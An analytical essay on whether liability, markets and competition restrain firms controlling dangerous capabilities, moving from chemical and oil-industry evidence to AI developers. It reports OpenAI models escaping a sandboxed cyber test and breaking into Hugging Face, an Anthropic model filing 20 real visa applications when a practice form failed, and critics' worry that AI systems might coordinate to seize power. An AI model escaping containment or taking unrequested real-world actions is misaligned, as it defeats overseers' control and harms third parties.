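# Do market incentives and cooperation restrain private firms that control dangerous capabilities?

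## The argument that ordinary incentives will restrain AI companies

Many private companies have the means to kill large numbers of people. A chemical firm could poison the town around its plant, and an electricity company could black out a city in midwinter. A dangerous capability is the physical or technical means to cause harm on that scale, by accident or on purpose, and its operator is the private firm that controls it. US regulators require any site that holds more than a set quantity of one of 140 listed chemicals to estimate how far its worst possible release could travel and how many people live inside that circle. Gottron and Shea (2020), in *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2019*, a memorandum for Congress, found about 12,000 such sites. At 83 of them the circle held a million people or more, and at another 362 it held between 100,000 and a million. A single release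 is unlikely to hurt everyone in the circle, because wind carries a gas cloud in one direction. Still, these plants operate year after year, and mass poisonings are rare, especially deliberate ones by a plant's owners.

A company that poisons its neighbours can expect to be sued and to lose customers and suppliers. Some economists expect the same pressures to restrain companies that build powerful AI, including frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Other researchers think the pressures are real but weaker in AI than in older industries.

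### What counts as restraint

Whether operators are restrained depends on what "restrained" means. The least demanding standard is that a firm never harms people deliberately, which nearly every chemical company meets. Another is that it has few accidents. Economists usually mean that the firm takes an efficient level of care, spending on safety up to the point where another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm, counting harm to everybody.

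A firm can intend no harm and have a clean accident record while still taking too little care. Suppose a $10 million valve would remove a 1% chance of a leak that does $5 billion of damage. The valve prevents $50 million of harm on average, so efficient care includes buying it. A firm that expects to pay for all the damage will buy the valve. A firm that expects to pay for a tenth of the damage would save itself only $5 million on average, so it won't, and it will still have a 99% chance of avoiding a leak. An efficient firm will also have some accidents, because preventing the last few would cost more than the damage they cause. A long period without accidents in a dangerous industry is therefore weaker evidence of good incentives than it looks.

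Who gets hurt also matters, as does whether the firm intended the harm. A customer accident harms the people who buy or use the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens, whose possible brake fault endangered the people inside. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, which Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful deaths and mental distress.

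The same brakes could also fail in front of a pedestrian. That would be a third-party accident, which harms people who have no dealings with the firm. The standard industrial example is a gas leak that drifts over a neighbouring street. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it.

AI provided an example in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test environment was supposed to limit their internet access. Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the models used substantial computing power to find a way out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for help with the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The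 Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That makes the breach an accident in the sense used here, even if the models acted purposefully.

Coercive use means deliberately using a capability, or threatening to use or withhold it, to gain money or power. For example, an electricity company could cut off a city until the council agreed to triple its rates. Askell and colleagues imagine an AI company whose tools for cyber offence and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. That lead could let the company undermine its competitors or seize resources.

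### Hanson's four premises

The economist Robin Hanson argued for trusting ordinary incentives in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay published in Quillette in April 2023, after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research. He predicts "lawful capitalism, with mostly gradual (albeit rapid) change overall". He expects many organisations to supply AI, and law and competition to push them to make it behave in civil ways that customers like. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk*, recommended the essay as "common sense throughout". Hanson's argument needs four premises, though he does not number them.

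Robin Hanson assumes that the organisations that make AI and the customers who use it "mostly pay the price" when it misbehaves. In many cases that is plainly right. In an earlier post on his blog Overcoming Bias, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, he imagines a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stops sending cars where passengers need them. The firm notices quickly and replaces the AI. He compares even the worst failures to military coups, or to managers stealing from a firm's owners. He thinks such failures are bad for the owners but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. He makes an exception for cars, planes and nuclear power plants, which can hurt bystanders.

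The Hugging Face break-in is partly a counterexample. Delangue asked OpenAI to publish the full record of what its models had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defence. OpenAI had publicly agreed to neither when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared later that month. Delangue had not sued, and no regulator had ordered disclosure. Yet the break-in still had consequences for OpenAI. Its staff said the investigation had taken 3 million hours of computing time on specialised AI chips. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports that infrastructure experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million. The company also said it was slowing its research to improve security, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that would depend partly on its reputation.

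These losses support Hanson's argument, because deterrence depends on what the firm loses, whether or not the victim receives any of it. But they have no fixed relation to the harm. They depended heavily on publicity and on a share sale that happened to be close, and Forlini points out that some of the computing may have come out of the existing research budget. A little-known firm with no share sale ahead of it might have lost far less from the same break-in. Where outsiders bear the harm, the firm is in the same position as the one that skipped the valve. Hanson accepts this, and writes in the Quillette essay that if failures might hurt outsiders more than the organisations behind them, the law should extend liability to cover such cases and perhaps require insurance.

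Hanson also argues that competition will limit the harm AIs do. In his scenario, the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors, which restrain them much as armies hold one another back or as a tenant's freedom to leave restrains a bad landlord. People who deal with a clever AI will also have AI advisers of their own. In a passage quoted in the critical reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says that large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with any individual, and that competition between them "keeps them tolerable".

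The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the argument that competition helps customers. When the company tried to analyse the attack, commercial AI tools blocked its requests to process the attacker's code because they could not distinguish a victim from a criminal. Hugging Face was able to switch to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it ran on its own servers to review more than 17,000 actions, The Next Web reported. If an AI company had no comparable rival, customers could not leave and nobody else would have the means to resist it, so coercive use would become the main worry. But even having many rivals would not be enough. People who are not customers cannot punish a company by switching, just as a pedestrian hit by a car cannot punish its maker that way, and rivals in a hurry may cut back on safety to keep up with one another.

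Hanson has defended the premise of gradual change longer than any other. In a 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he already expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late to act on them. He argues that most innovation in history has come in small steps, and that even the industrial revolution was fast without being "lumpy", his word for progress that arrives in a few giant leaps. The premise matters because lawsuits and lost sales punish companies after the harm is done. AISafety.info's *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways* gives the example of a household robot that stabs its owner instead of putting the knife in the dishwasher. The family sues, other buyers choose another brand, and over time manufacturers build better robots. This process takes several rounds of failure, and society has to be able to recover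 from each one.

Hanson expects small, "albeit rapid", steps, and their speed is a problem for his argument. Small steps keep any one developer from getting far ahead of the rest, but if they come quickly, they do not give courts and legislatures time to catch up. Askell and colleagues note that liability and regulation could be too slow even when progress is continuous. When Hanson wrote his essay, he could say that AIs were "not powerful enough to cause us harm". A little over three years later, OpenAI's models broke into another company without anyone telling them to. The incident can be read as a sign of how little time there is for correction, or as what Hanson predicted, a visible failure that did fairly little damage, came before any catastrophe and prompted repairs. Both readings seem fair, and one incident is not enough evidence to choose between them.

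The last premise is that law stays stronger than any firm. Hanson says economists think people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, not out of kindness, and that even very powerful organisations are careful to seek broad support. He expects AIs, and the companies that own them, to face the same threats. The US government did show some strength in 2026. President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems in June, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, Fatimah reported. This is good evidence that the state could still make a frontier developer wait, but not that the developer would have waited otherwise.

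If this premise fails, the others fail too. A court cannot collect damages from a firm that can ignore it, and a customer cannot switch suppliers once the supplier has disabled the army and the judges, which is roughly how AISafety.info puts the objection. Hanson answers from the earlier premises that with many rivals and small steps, no firm and no AI gets far enough ahead to defy everyone else. His critics reply that even if each AI system improved smoothly, the systems might become able to coordinate to take power, in which case the rivals would no longer check one another.

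### Two rules of liability

Hanson's concession about outsiders leaves open which kind of liability the law should impose. Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If the chemical plant without the valve leaks, a court that applies negligence must decide whether a reasonable firm would have bought one. A court that applies strict liability doesn't have to decide this, and the firm itself has to compare the valve's cost with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

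In his 2023 Overcoming Bias post *Foom Liability*, Hanson explains that the law generally uses negligence for familiar activities, such as driving, and strict liability for unfamiliar ones, such as using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where courts find it hard to say how much care is enough. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses the same two examples in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* and would class frontier AI with them, because it can create large risks for others even when its developers are careful.

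Hanson's proposal addresses "foom", a scenario in which an AI improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners and overpowers everyone. He thinks this is very unlikely, but he reasons that for every such disaster there would be many near misses, and that a developer who fears paying for a near miss will also take care to avoid the disaster. He would therefore make liability strict and set damages by the formula D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to victims, M is a fixed extra sum, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner and the theft of other people's property.

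With M at $1 million and F at 2, an AI that did $10 million of harm with no warning signs would cost its owner $11 million. With three warning signs, the owner would owe $88 million. Owners would have to carry insurance for harms larger than they could pay for themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known pessimist about AI, said he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced the scheme worldwide. So the economist who trusts ordinary incentives would add a good deal to ordinary law for the worst cases.

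### Three pushes towards responsible development

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, start from similar economics to Hanson but end up less confident that ordinary incentives will restrain AI companies. They say that market forces, liability law, and regulation by government or industry all push companies to develop products responsibly. Buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, and a firm with a bad reputation loses future sales. Liability and regulation cover the cases that buyers miss. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about the expected harm, companies would invest the right amount in safety.

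They argue that all three pressures exist in AI, but that each is weaker there. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect the flight software. They could wait to see which products fail, but that is a bad plan if the first failure is catastrophic. Developers may not know whether their models are safe either, because neural networks, the systems behind modern AI, are hard to interpret. An overconfident company will underspend on safety even without bad intent.

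Hanson, by contrast, assumes that suppliers usually test and monitor their AIs in great detail, because doing so is cheap and they are liable for the damage their AIs cause. The July break-in is evidence against this, and it suggests that a company can have these incentives and still monitor poorly. OpenAI had to search more than 7 billion logs afterward, and Delangue told Forlini that he did not know why any frontier lab would fail to watch its agents' logs constantly.

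Some of the people AI affects are not customers. Courts use software to predict whether an accused person will reoffend, and a biased prediction harms the accused, who did not buy the software. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are so diffuse that a court could hardly attribute them to one company. Regulation might address these problems, but regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily. Askell and colleagues think that markets and liability might do little to restrain companies if progress came in sudden leaps, because the reward for a huge lead would have almost nothing to do with what customers want.

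They acknowledge that their analysis is pessimistic. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage and that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe but call a kind of "worst case scenario". A developer would be under less pressure if its staff cared about safety and latecomers did well in its market.

Their paper also bears on the example of the chemical plants. They ask why drug companies don't keep cutting safety to outpace each other, if haste pays. The most plausible answer, they say, is that regulation, liability and market forces have already made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, the record of older industries shows what incentives can do after legislators and courts have spent decades strengthening them, and it is weaker evidence about a young industry where that work has barely begun.

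Since 2019, EU regulators have gained the power to fine companies under the AI Act, the Union's main AI law, for failing to disclose certain AI interactions. American courts may move more slowly. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, and the industry has not yet settled what counts as reasonable care.

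## How far liability deters, and where bankruptcy ends it

Negligence and strict liability change a firm's behavior only if the firm expects to pay for the harm it causes. Sometimes it has good reason not to, because its victims may never learn what harmed them or be able to prove it. Even if they win in court, the firm may owe more than it owns. Economists have studied both situations, mostly in the chemical and oil industries, and found that firms took less care than they should in each.

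### When a precaution pays for itself

Much of this work starts from the model in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). A firm spends an amount x on care, which determines the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm H. Efficient care minimises x + p(x)H, the cost of care plus the expected harm, and a firm that must pay for all the harm will choose it. But if the firm's assets A are smaller than H, it can lose only A, so it minimises x + p(x)A. A firm with $500 million in assets therefore takes the same care to prevent a $1 billion accident as a $500 million one.

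A firm that could not pay in full for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof, so liability deters it too little. Shavell applies the term to anyone in this position, including those with substantial assets. He notes that liability for a drug with bad side effects could use up everything even a large company owns.

For a decision about one particular precaution, the model comes down to a short rule. Under strict liability, the firm takes the precaution if

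c < Δp × q × min(H, A)

Here c is the cost of the precaution, Δp is the resulting drop in the probability of an accident, and q is the chance that the victims can make the firm pay. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. Shavell's 1986 model in effect sets q at 1.

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would do $1 billion of harm, and a better cooling system, at $4 million a year, would cut the yearly probability of the accident from 1% to 0.4%. The system prevents 0.6% × $1 billion = $6 million of harm a year on average, so it is worth having. A firm that can afford to pay for the harm, and is sure it would have to, will install the system. A firm with only $500 million can lose no more than that, so the system saves it 0.6% × $500 million = $3 million a year. That is less than the system costs, so the firm won't install it. Nor will a firm that has the full $1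 billion but only a 50% chance of having to pay, because the system also saves it $3 million a year.

A judgment-proof firm may still spend on safety. The firm with $500 million would buy an equally good cooling system for $2 million. It would skip systems that cost between $3 million and $6 million, which are worth the money to society but not to the firm. In Shavell's model, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above that level, care increases with assets.

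Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, propose separating two problems that economists have often treated as one, defendants who escape liability and defendants who cannot pay. The cooling system example supports the distinction. If victims collect only half the time, a court can compensate by doubling the damages. A firm with $2 billion would then once again save $6 million a year by installing the cooling system, so it would buy it. Doubling the damages would have no effect on a firm with $500 million, which could not have paid the original sum. Similarly, the multiplier in Hanson's formula for AI accidents has no effect on a developer whose money has already run out, so his scheme depends heavily on the insurance he would also require.

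Shavell points out that negligence gives firms a stronger incentive than strict liability, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose a court would count the cooling system as reasonable care by the firm with $500 million. Without the system, the firm has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, an average loss of $5 million a year. With it, the firm spends $4 million and owes no damages, so it installs the system. In this example, a firm needs more than $400 million for negligence to make the system worth installing, compared with about $667 million under strict liability.

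That advantage disappears if the court excuses a firm without the cooling system from liability for accidents that the system would not have prevented. Installing the system then again saves the firm $3 million.

Limited assets also affect which firms enter a dangerous business. Shavell (2005) observes that people who might be judgment-proof engage in harmful activities too often as well as too carelessly. Even with the cooling system, the plant in the example costs society $8 million a year: $4 million for the system and $4 million in average harm from the remaining accidents. It should operate only if it earns more than that. A firm with $100 million would leave out the cooling system, expect to lose $1 million a year to accidents, and open the plant for any profit above $1 million. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem even for rich firms, because a careful firm pays for none of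 the remaining harm.

Such a firm also won't be keen to insure itself. Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. If he buys full cover, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have had to bear. Unless the law requires insurance, the firms whose victims need it most therefore have the least reason to buy it.

### DuPont and the chance of having to pay

In 1984 DuPont was one of the largest and most respected companies in America. It could afford to pay for a great deal of harm, so it is a good case for studying q by itself. At a plant in West Virginia, the company made the non-stick coating Teflon using a chemical called PFOA, or C8. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of C8 through its outflow pipes, smokestacks and landfills. An independent science panel later linked the chemical to six diseases, including kidney and testicular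 cancer. By 2012, about 3,500 of the 70,000 people who drank the contaminated water had one of those diagnoses, though some of them would have fallen ill anyway. The harm was a by-product of making Teflon, and DuPont had been warned about it. It was not coercive use, because the company gained nothing from its neighbours' illness.

Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed DuPont's decision to keep using the chemical C8 from thousands of internal documents that came out when the company's neighbours sued. By the end of the 1970s, company scientists knew that C8 was toxic and built up in the body. In 1981, after a study found defects in the fetuses of exposed rats, DuPont monitored the babies of seven pregnant employees who worked with C8. Two of the babies had eye and nostril defects. In 1984 the company quietly had employees collect tap water near the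 plant and found C8 in it. Executives met that May to decide whether to stop using C8, keep using it and incinerate the waste, or keep using it without incinerating the waste. They chose the last option and then more than doubled production.

According to a memo from the meeting, the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. From these figures, Shapira and Zingales calculated a lifetime cost of $18.8 million in 1984 money. Even counting only the six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest, and valuing each lost life at $3.6 million, they estimated the harm at $369 million, about twenty times the cost of the incinerator. DuPont could have prevented most of the harm without giving up Teflon, which would have been a harder choice because they estimated the future profits from using C8 at about $1.1 billion.

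DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and health monitoring. But the first large payments came in 2005, and the largest, $670 million, in 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these sums at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, and find they were worth only about $100 million when the executives met. An $18.8 million incinerator that might save $100 million is worth buying only if the chance of having to pay is above 19%.

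Delay caused much of this, because it weakens deterrence just as a low q does. At that interest rate, a dollar due in 2017 was worth less than five cents in 1984. If DuPont had expected to pay the same $1.1 billion immediately, a 2% chance of having to pay would have justified the incinerator.

The 19% is a rough figure. It leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, which would lower it. It also assumes that an incinerator in 1984 would have spared the company every later payment. That seems to overstate the savings, because the plant had been releasing C8 since 1951 and DuPont would have owed something for those years anyway. Correcting for this would raise the figure and make pollution look even more profitable.

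Shapira and Zingales admit that they can't know whether the executives put the chance of having to pay below 19%, but they argue that it took four unlikely events to make DuPont pay. First, the neighbours found a lawyer, Robert Bilott, who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to read their files. Second, DuPont's staff wrote candid emails when few people realised that a court could demand them. Third, West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Fourth, Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to give blood and answer questions, which produced a study of 65,000 people. If each event had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%.

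I would not rely on that calculation. Almost any outcome looks improbable once someone lists the steps that led to it, and the case might have reached court in other ways. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered lighter penalties to chemical companies that reported risks they had kept to themselves. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. Companies that had held back so much probably did not expect to be caught.

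The documents are less clear about whether the executives calculated that polluting would be profitable. Company insiders called C8 DuPont's "number one legal issue", so at least some of them expected large legal costs. But the 1984 memo records a consensus that C8 "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo left out key findings, and that the company repeatedly chose not to learn more. Polluting could well have been the profitable choice, whether or not anyone at the meeting calculated this.

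The case also suggests that q is partly under the firm's control. A DuPont lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8. When scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the chemical's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When tests near the plant found C8 above the company's own safety limit of 1 part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. Shapira and Zingales doubt that heavier penalties would have helped much, because they also give a firm more reason to hide what it knows.

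They chose DuPont partly because standard theories would expect it to behave well, since it had a reputation to protect and plenty of money for safety. Its failure is a serious problem for the idea that such companies can be left to police themselves. But a single case cannot show how common such decisions are, and C8 was unusually hard to trace because it was an obscure chemical that did its damage over decades, through diseases that also have other causes. After a plant explodes, the neighbours quickly know whom to sue, so liability should deter a chemical company from risking an explosion much more than from slowly poisoning a town.

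### Texas drillers who could not pay

Unlike DuPont, many Texas oil and gas operators were tiny around 2000. According to the online appendix to Boomhower's study, a fifth of them took in less than about $27,000 a year, and four-fifths less than about $1.05 million. He puts the cost of contaminating a single source of drinking water at more than $4 million, so most of these firms could not have come close to paying for one such accident with a year's revenue.

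In June 2001 the Texas legislature passed a law requiring every operator to post a bond or buy insurance against environmental costs. Each firm had to comply at its first annual licence renewal after the law took effect in March 2002. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the change to study what happens when firms can no longer escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. The state had assigned each firm its renewal month, so firms could not choose to comply late. He could therefore compare the output of firms that already had a bond with that of similar firms that did not yet need one. His data covered 10,489 operators.

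About 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the rule came in, up from 16.5% the year before, while the exit rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The smaller firms that stayed cut production by about 5% when they became bonded. He found no such drop at licence renewals in other years. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. This fits Shavell's prediction about activity, since some of these firms had been in business only because they weren't paying for the risk.

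After the rule, firms that left the industry abandoned about 3 unplugged wells a month, down from about 16. An unplugged well can leak into groundwater or give off methane. Boomhower roughly estimates that each one does about $120,000 of damage, while the state spent about $14,000 to plug one. Violations of water-protection rules also fell by about a quarter. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that this fall came among small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. That fits the liability model, since a firm that could already pay for the damage it caused has no new reason to be careful.

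Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. This is the most striking result but also the least certain. When Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51%, with a wide margin of error. Half of the blowout records lacked the number that would tie them to a drilling permit, so he had to use statewide monthly totals and could not check whether small firms were responsible for the improvement. He also dates the fall from when the law passed, nine months before any firm had to comply. Perhaps firms were preparing for it, or perhaps something else improved drilling that summer. He checked the state's other rule changes from those years and found that most were procedural.

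The study's data also do not separate two possible reasons drillers became more careful, which matters for applying the findings elsewhere. The rule made more money available to pay for damage, but it also brought in insurers, who looked at each firm's finances and safety record before setting a price. Some of the firms that left may not have deserved to. In Wyoming, where operators also need bonds, the head of a small oil company told Cowboy State Daily that he had tried several times to buy a $25,000 bond and found nobody willing to sell him one (*Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool*, 2026). An insurer may turn down a firm because it is dangerous or because it is too small to be worth assessing.

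### Moving the hazard to a smaller company

A large firm can get some of the advantages of a small one by selling its most dangerous work to a company with few assets, or by moving that work into a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. The law normally treats the subsidiary's debts as the subsidiary's own. If a parent company worth $10 billion puts a plant in a subsidiary worth $50 million, then A in the rule is $50 million, even though the same people own everything.

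In 1990, the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries between 1967 and 1980 and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. They focused on hazards whose harm takes years to appear, such as workers' exposure to carcinogens. The result fits the theory, but because it rests on counts of firms, it does not show that the new small firms were more careless than the large ones they replaced. A lot else also changed in American industry over those thirteen years.

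Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked sales of oil and gas wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania from 1992 to 2023. A typical well changed hands every 13 years, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Old wells that produced little often went from large companies to small ones with little capital. Wells that had recently changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged at the end of their lives. Plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, so owners save a substantial amount if they can avoid it.

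Armitage and colleagues found that plugging changed after a sale, but the wells produced similar amounts. An innocent explanation for the sales is that small companies may be better at running old wells cheaply, but the production figures give little sign that the new owners were getting more out of them. The sellers may still have picked out wells that would be unusually expensive to plug, in which case the sale itself explains less of the gap in plugging than it seems to.

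The best evidence on subsidiaries comes from a Supreme Court case. Under the Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the EPA could bill a parent company if the subsidiary that ran the site went broke. In some parts of the country, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have. In others, it was usually liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. In 1998, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court sided largely with the parents. It held that ordinary oversight, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, did not make a parent liable.

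The ruling gave parent companies new protection in about half the country and changed little in the rest. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used that difference to measure the protection's effect. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 plants each, from 1994 to 2003. They compared plants with the same parent, and plants using the same chemicals, across court districts. In the five years after the ruling, plants with newly protected parents released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. Investment in cleaner production processes fell by 15–17%. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were polluting more because they took less care, not because they were busier.

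The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances. That supports the judgment-proof explanation in particular, because a parent needs protection from its subsidiary's debts only when the subsidiary can't pay them. Investors seem to have recognized the ruling's value to parents, since shares in the most exposed ones gained about 1% more than otherwise expected around the time of the oral arguments.

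A rise of 5–9% is not enormous. Other federal rules still governed how working plants disposed of their waste, and the ruling removed only one route by which a parent might have to pay. The companies also reported their own emissions, though government audits have found the figures fairly accurate. The study measured routine pollution, which a plant manager can adjust a little each year. It does not show whether the same managers would have allowed a slightly higher chance of a rare disaster, which would be very hard to test because there are so few disasters to count.

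The same results also give some reason for hope, because if firms pollute more when some of their liability is removed, liability must have been restraining them. Akey and Appel also found that, before the ruling, plants in the stricter districts did more to prevent pollution, and they cite earlier work that linked strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. The Texas results also support this reading. Hanson is right that firms respond to the prospect of paying, and the evidence suggests that they respond even to fairly small changes in it.

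Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal later found a much larger but less reliable figure in a study of 7,400 sites owned by the 67 largest American chemical groups. Each extra layer of companies between a site and its ultimate parent was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to a 2024 summary by the Strategic Management Society. The dirtiest sites tended to be far down the chain, especially when the parent had its headquarters in a state with strict environmental rules. This could mean that parents use the layers to avoid liability, since those facing stricter enforcement have more to gain from legal distance. But a group may also keep its heavy manufacturing in separate companies for other reasons, such as having bought those companies whole. Akey and Appel compared similar plants before and after a change that the plants did not choose, so their 5–9% is the better estimate of the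 effect of legal protection alone.

Bankruptcy doesn't always cancel the duty to clean up. The research institute IEEFA explains that federal law ranks clean-up obligations high among a bankrupt oil company's debts, and they can come ahead of what it owes investors. But a financial analyst told DeSmog for *Faltering Oil and Gas Firms Are Leaving a Multi-billion Dollar Cleanup Bill* that state regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there". A high rank helps little if the company has no assets left.

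Large firms, too, can be unable to pay what they owe. The EPA brought Superfund claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies filed for bankruptcy, and Akey and Appel report that the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim. Taxpayers often pay the rest. A 2021 infrastructure law set aside $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026).

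### Why a firm that cannot pay might still be careful

A firm with limited assets might take more care than the simple rule predicts. One reason is that safety spending and damages come out of the same assets. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the victims take whatever is left, so the firm would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway. In effect, the victims pay for part of the precautions. Shavell mentioned this in a footnote and called it unimportant. In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard showed that it could lead a firm that cannot pay damages in full to take too much care, the reverse of the usual result.

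A hypothetical firm has $95 million and might cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. It can cut the chance of an accident from 20% to 10% by spending $10.2 million on a precaution. This costs slightly more than the $10 million of harm it prevents on average. The firm would still buy the precaution, because doing so raises its expected wealth from $76 million (an 80% chance of keeping $95 million) to $76.3 million (a 90% chance of keeping $84.8 million).

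This works because the accident is so likely. In the chemical plant example, where the chance of an accident is 1% at most, the firm with $500 million would pay up to $3.012 million for the cooling system instead of $3 million. Only a firm with assets between $996 million and $1 billion could take too much care. Beard's point may matter for businesses that are often close to bankruptcy, but Shavell's footnote was about right for rare disasters.

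Fear of ruin can have a similar effect. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some people who could not pay damages in full will spend more on care than people who could, if they dislike risk enough. This may well apply to someone whose savings are all in one oil company. It applies less to a large company, because its shareholders can spread their money across many firms and need not fear losing any one of them.

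A firm's future profits are probably a stronger restraint. Suppose the firm with $500 million in assets also expects future profits worth $600 million today. Its owners would lose both if it went under, so they have $1.1 billion at stake. In the model, the firm would then take the full $1 billion of harm into account and install the cooling system. Expected profits can therefore make a firm more careful than its assets alone would, even if its victims could never collect those profits.

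But the owners must expect to lose the business, and bankruptcy often lets a company keep operating while it settles its debts, as the Californian utility PG&E has done twice. Managers must also care about profits made after they leave. By the time news of C8 came out, DuPont's decision-makers from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press.

A firm in financial trouble has less of a future to protect and needs cash now. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists this pressure to survive as a separate problem from being judgment-proof, since it can distort a firm's choices even when the firm could still pay for an accident. It may also help explain why, as Akey and Appel found, the extra pollution after the Bestfoods ruling came mainly from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental debts.

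## Liability law applied to AI developers

The Trump administration is relying on liability more than on new safety rules to restrain AI companies. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, also thinks existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026).

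On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had taken several unrequested actions during testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The task force said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but did not say what the consequences would be.

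Drillers and chemical companies took more care when they expected to pay for harm, which gives some support to holding AI developers liable. But many lawyers doubt that existing law would make developers pay for much of what their AI agents do. These systems carry out tasks over many steps, for example by browsing websites and running code. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when software acts without instructions. According to Stanciuc, Gabriel Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

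### What a victim would have to prove

American courts usually start from industry practice when deciding what counts as reasonable care, but they can find that practice inadequate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse poor monitoring of its models by showing that its rivals' monitoring was just as poor.

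Voluntary standards can matter in court. In October, three federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training. A judge could treat these practices as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. An administration that prefers lawsuits to rules may therefore still help set the standard that courts apply.

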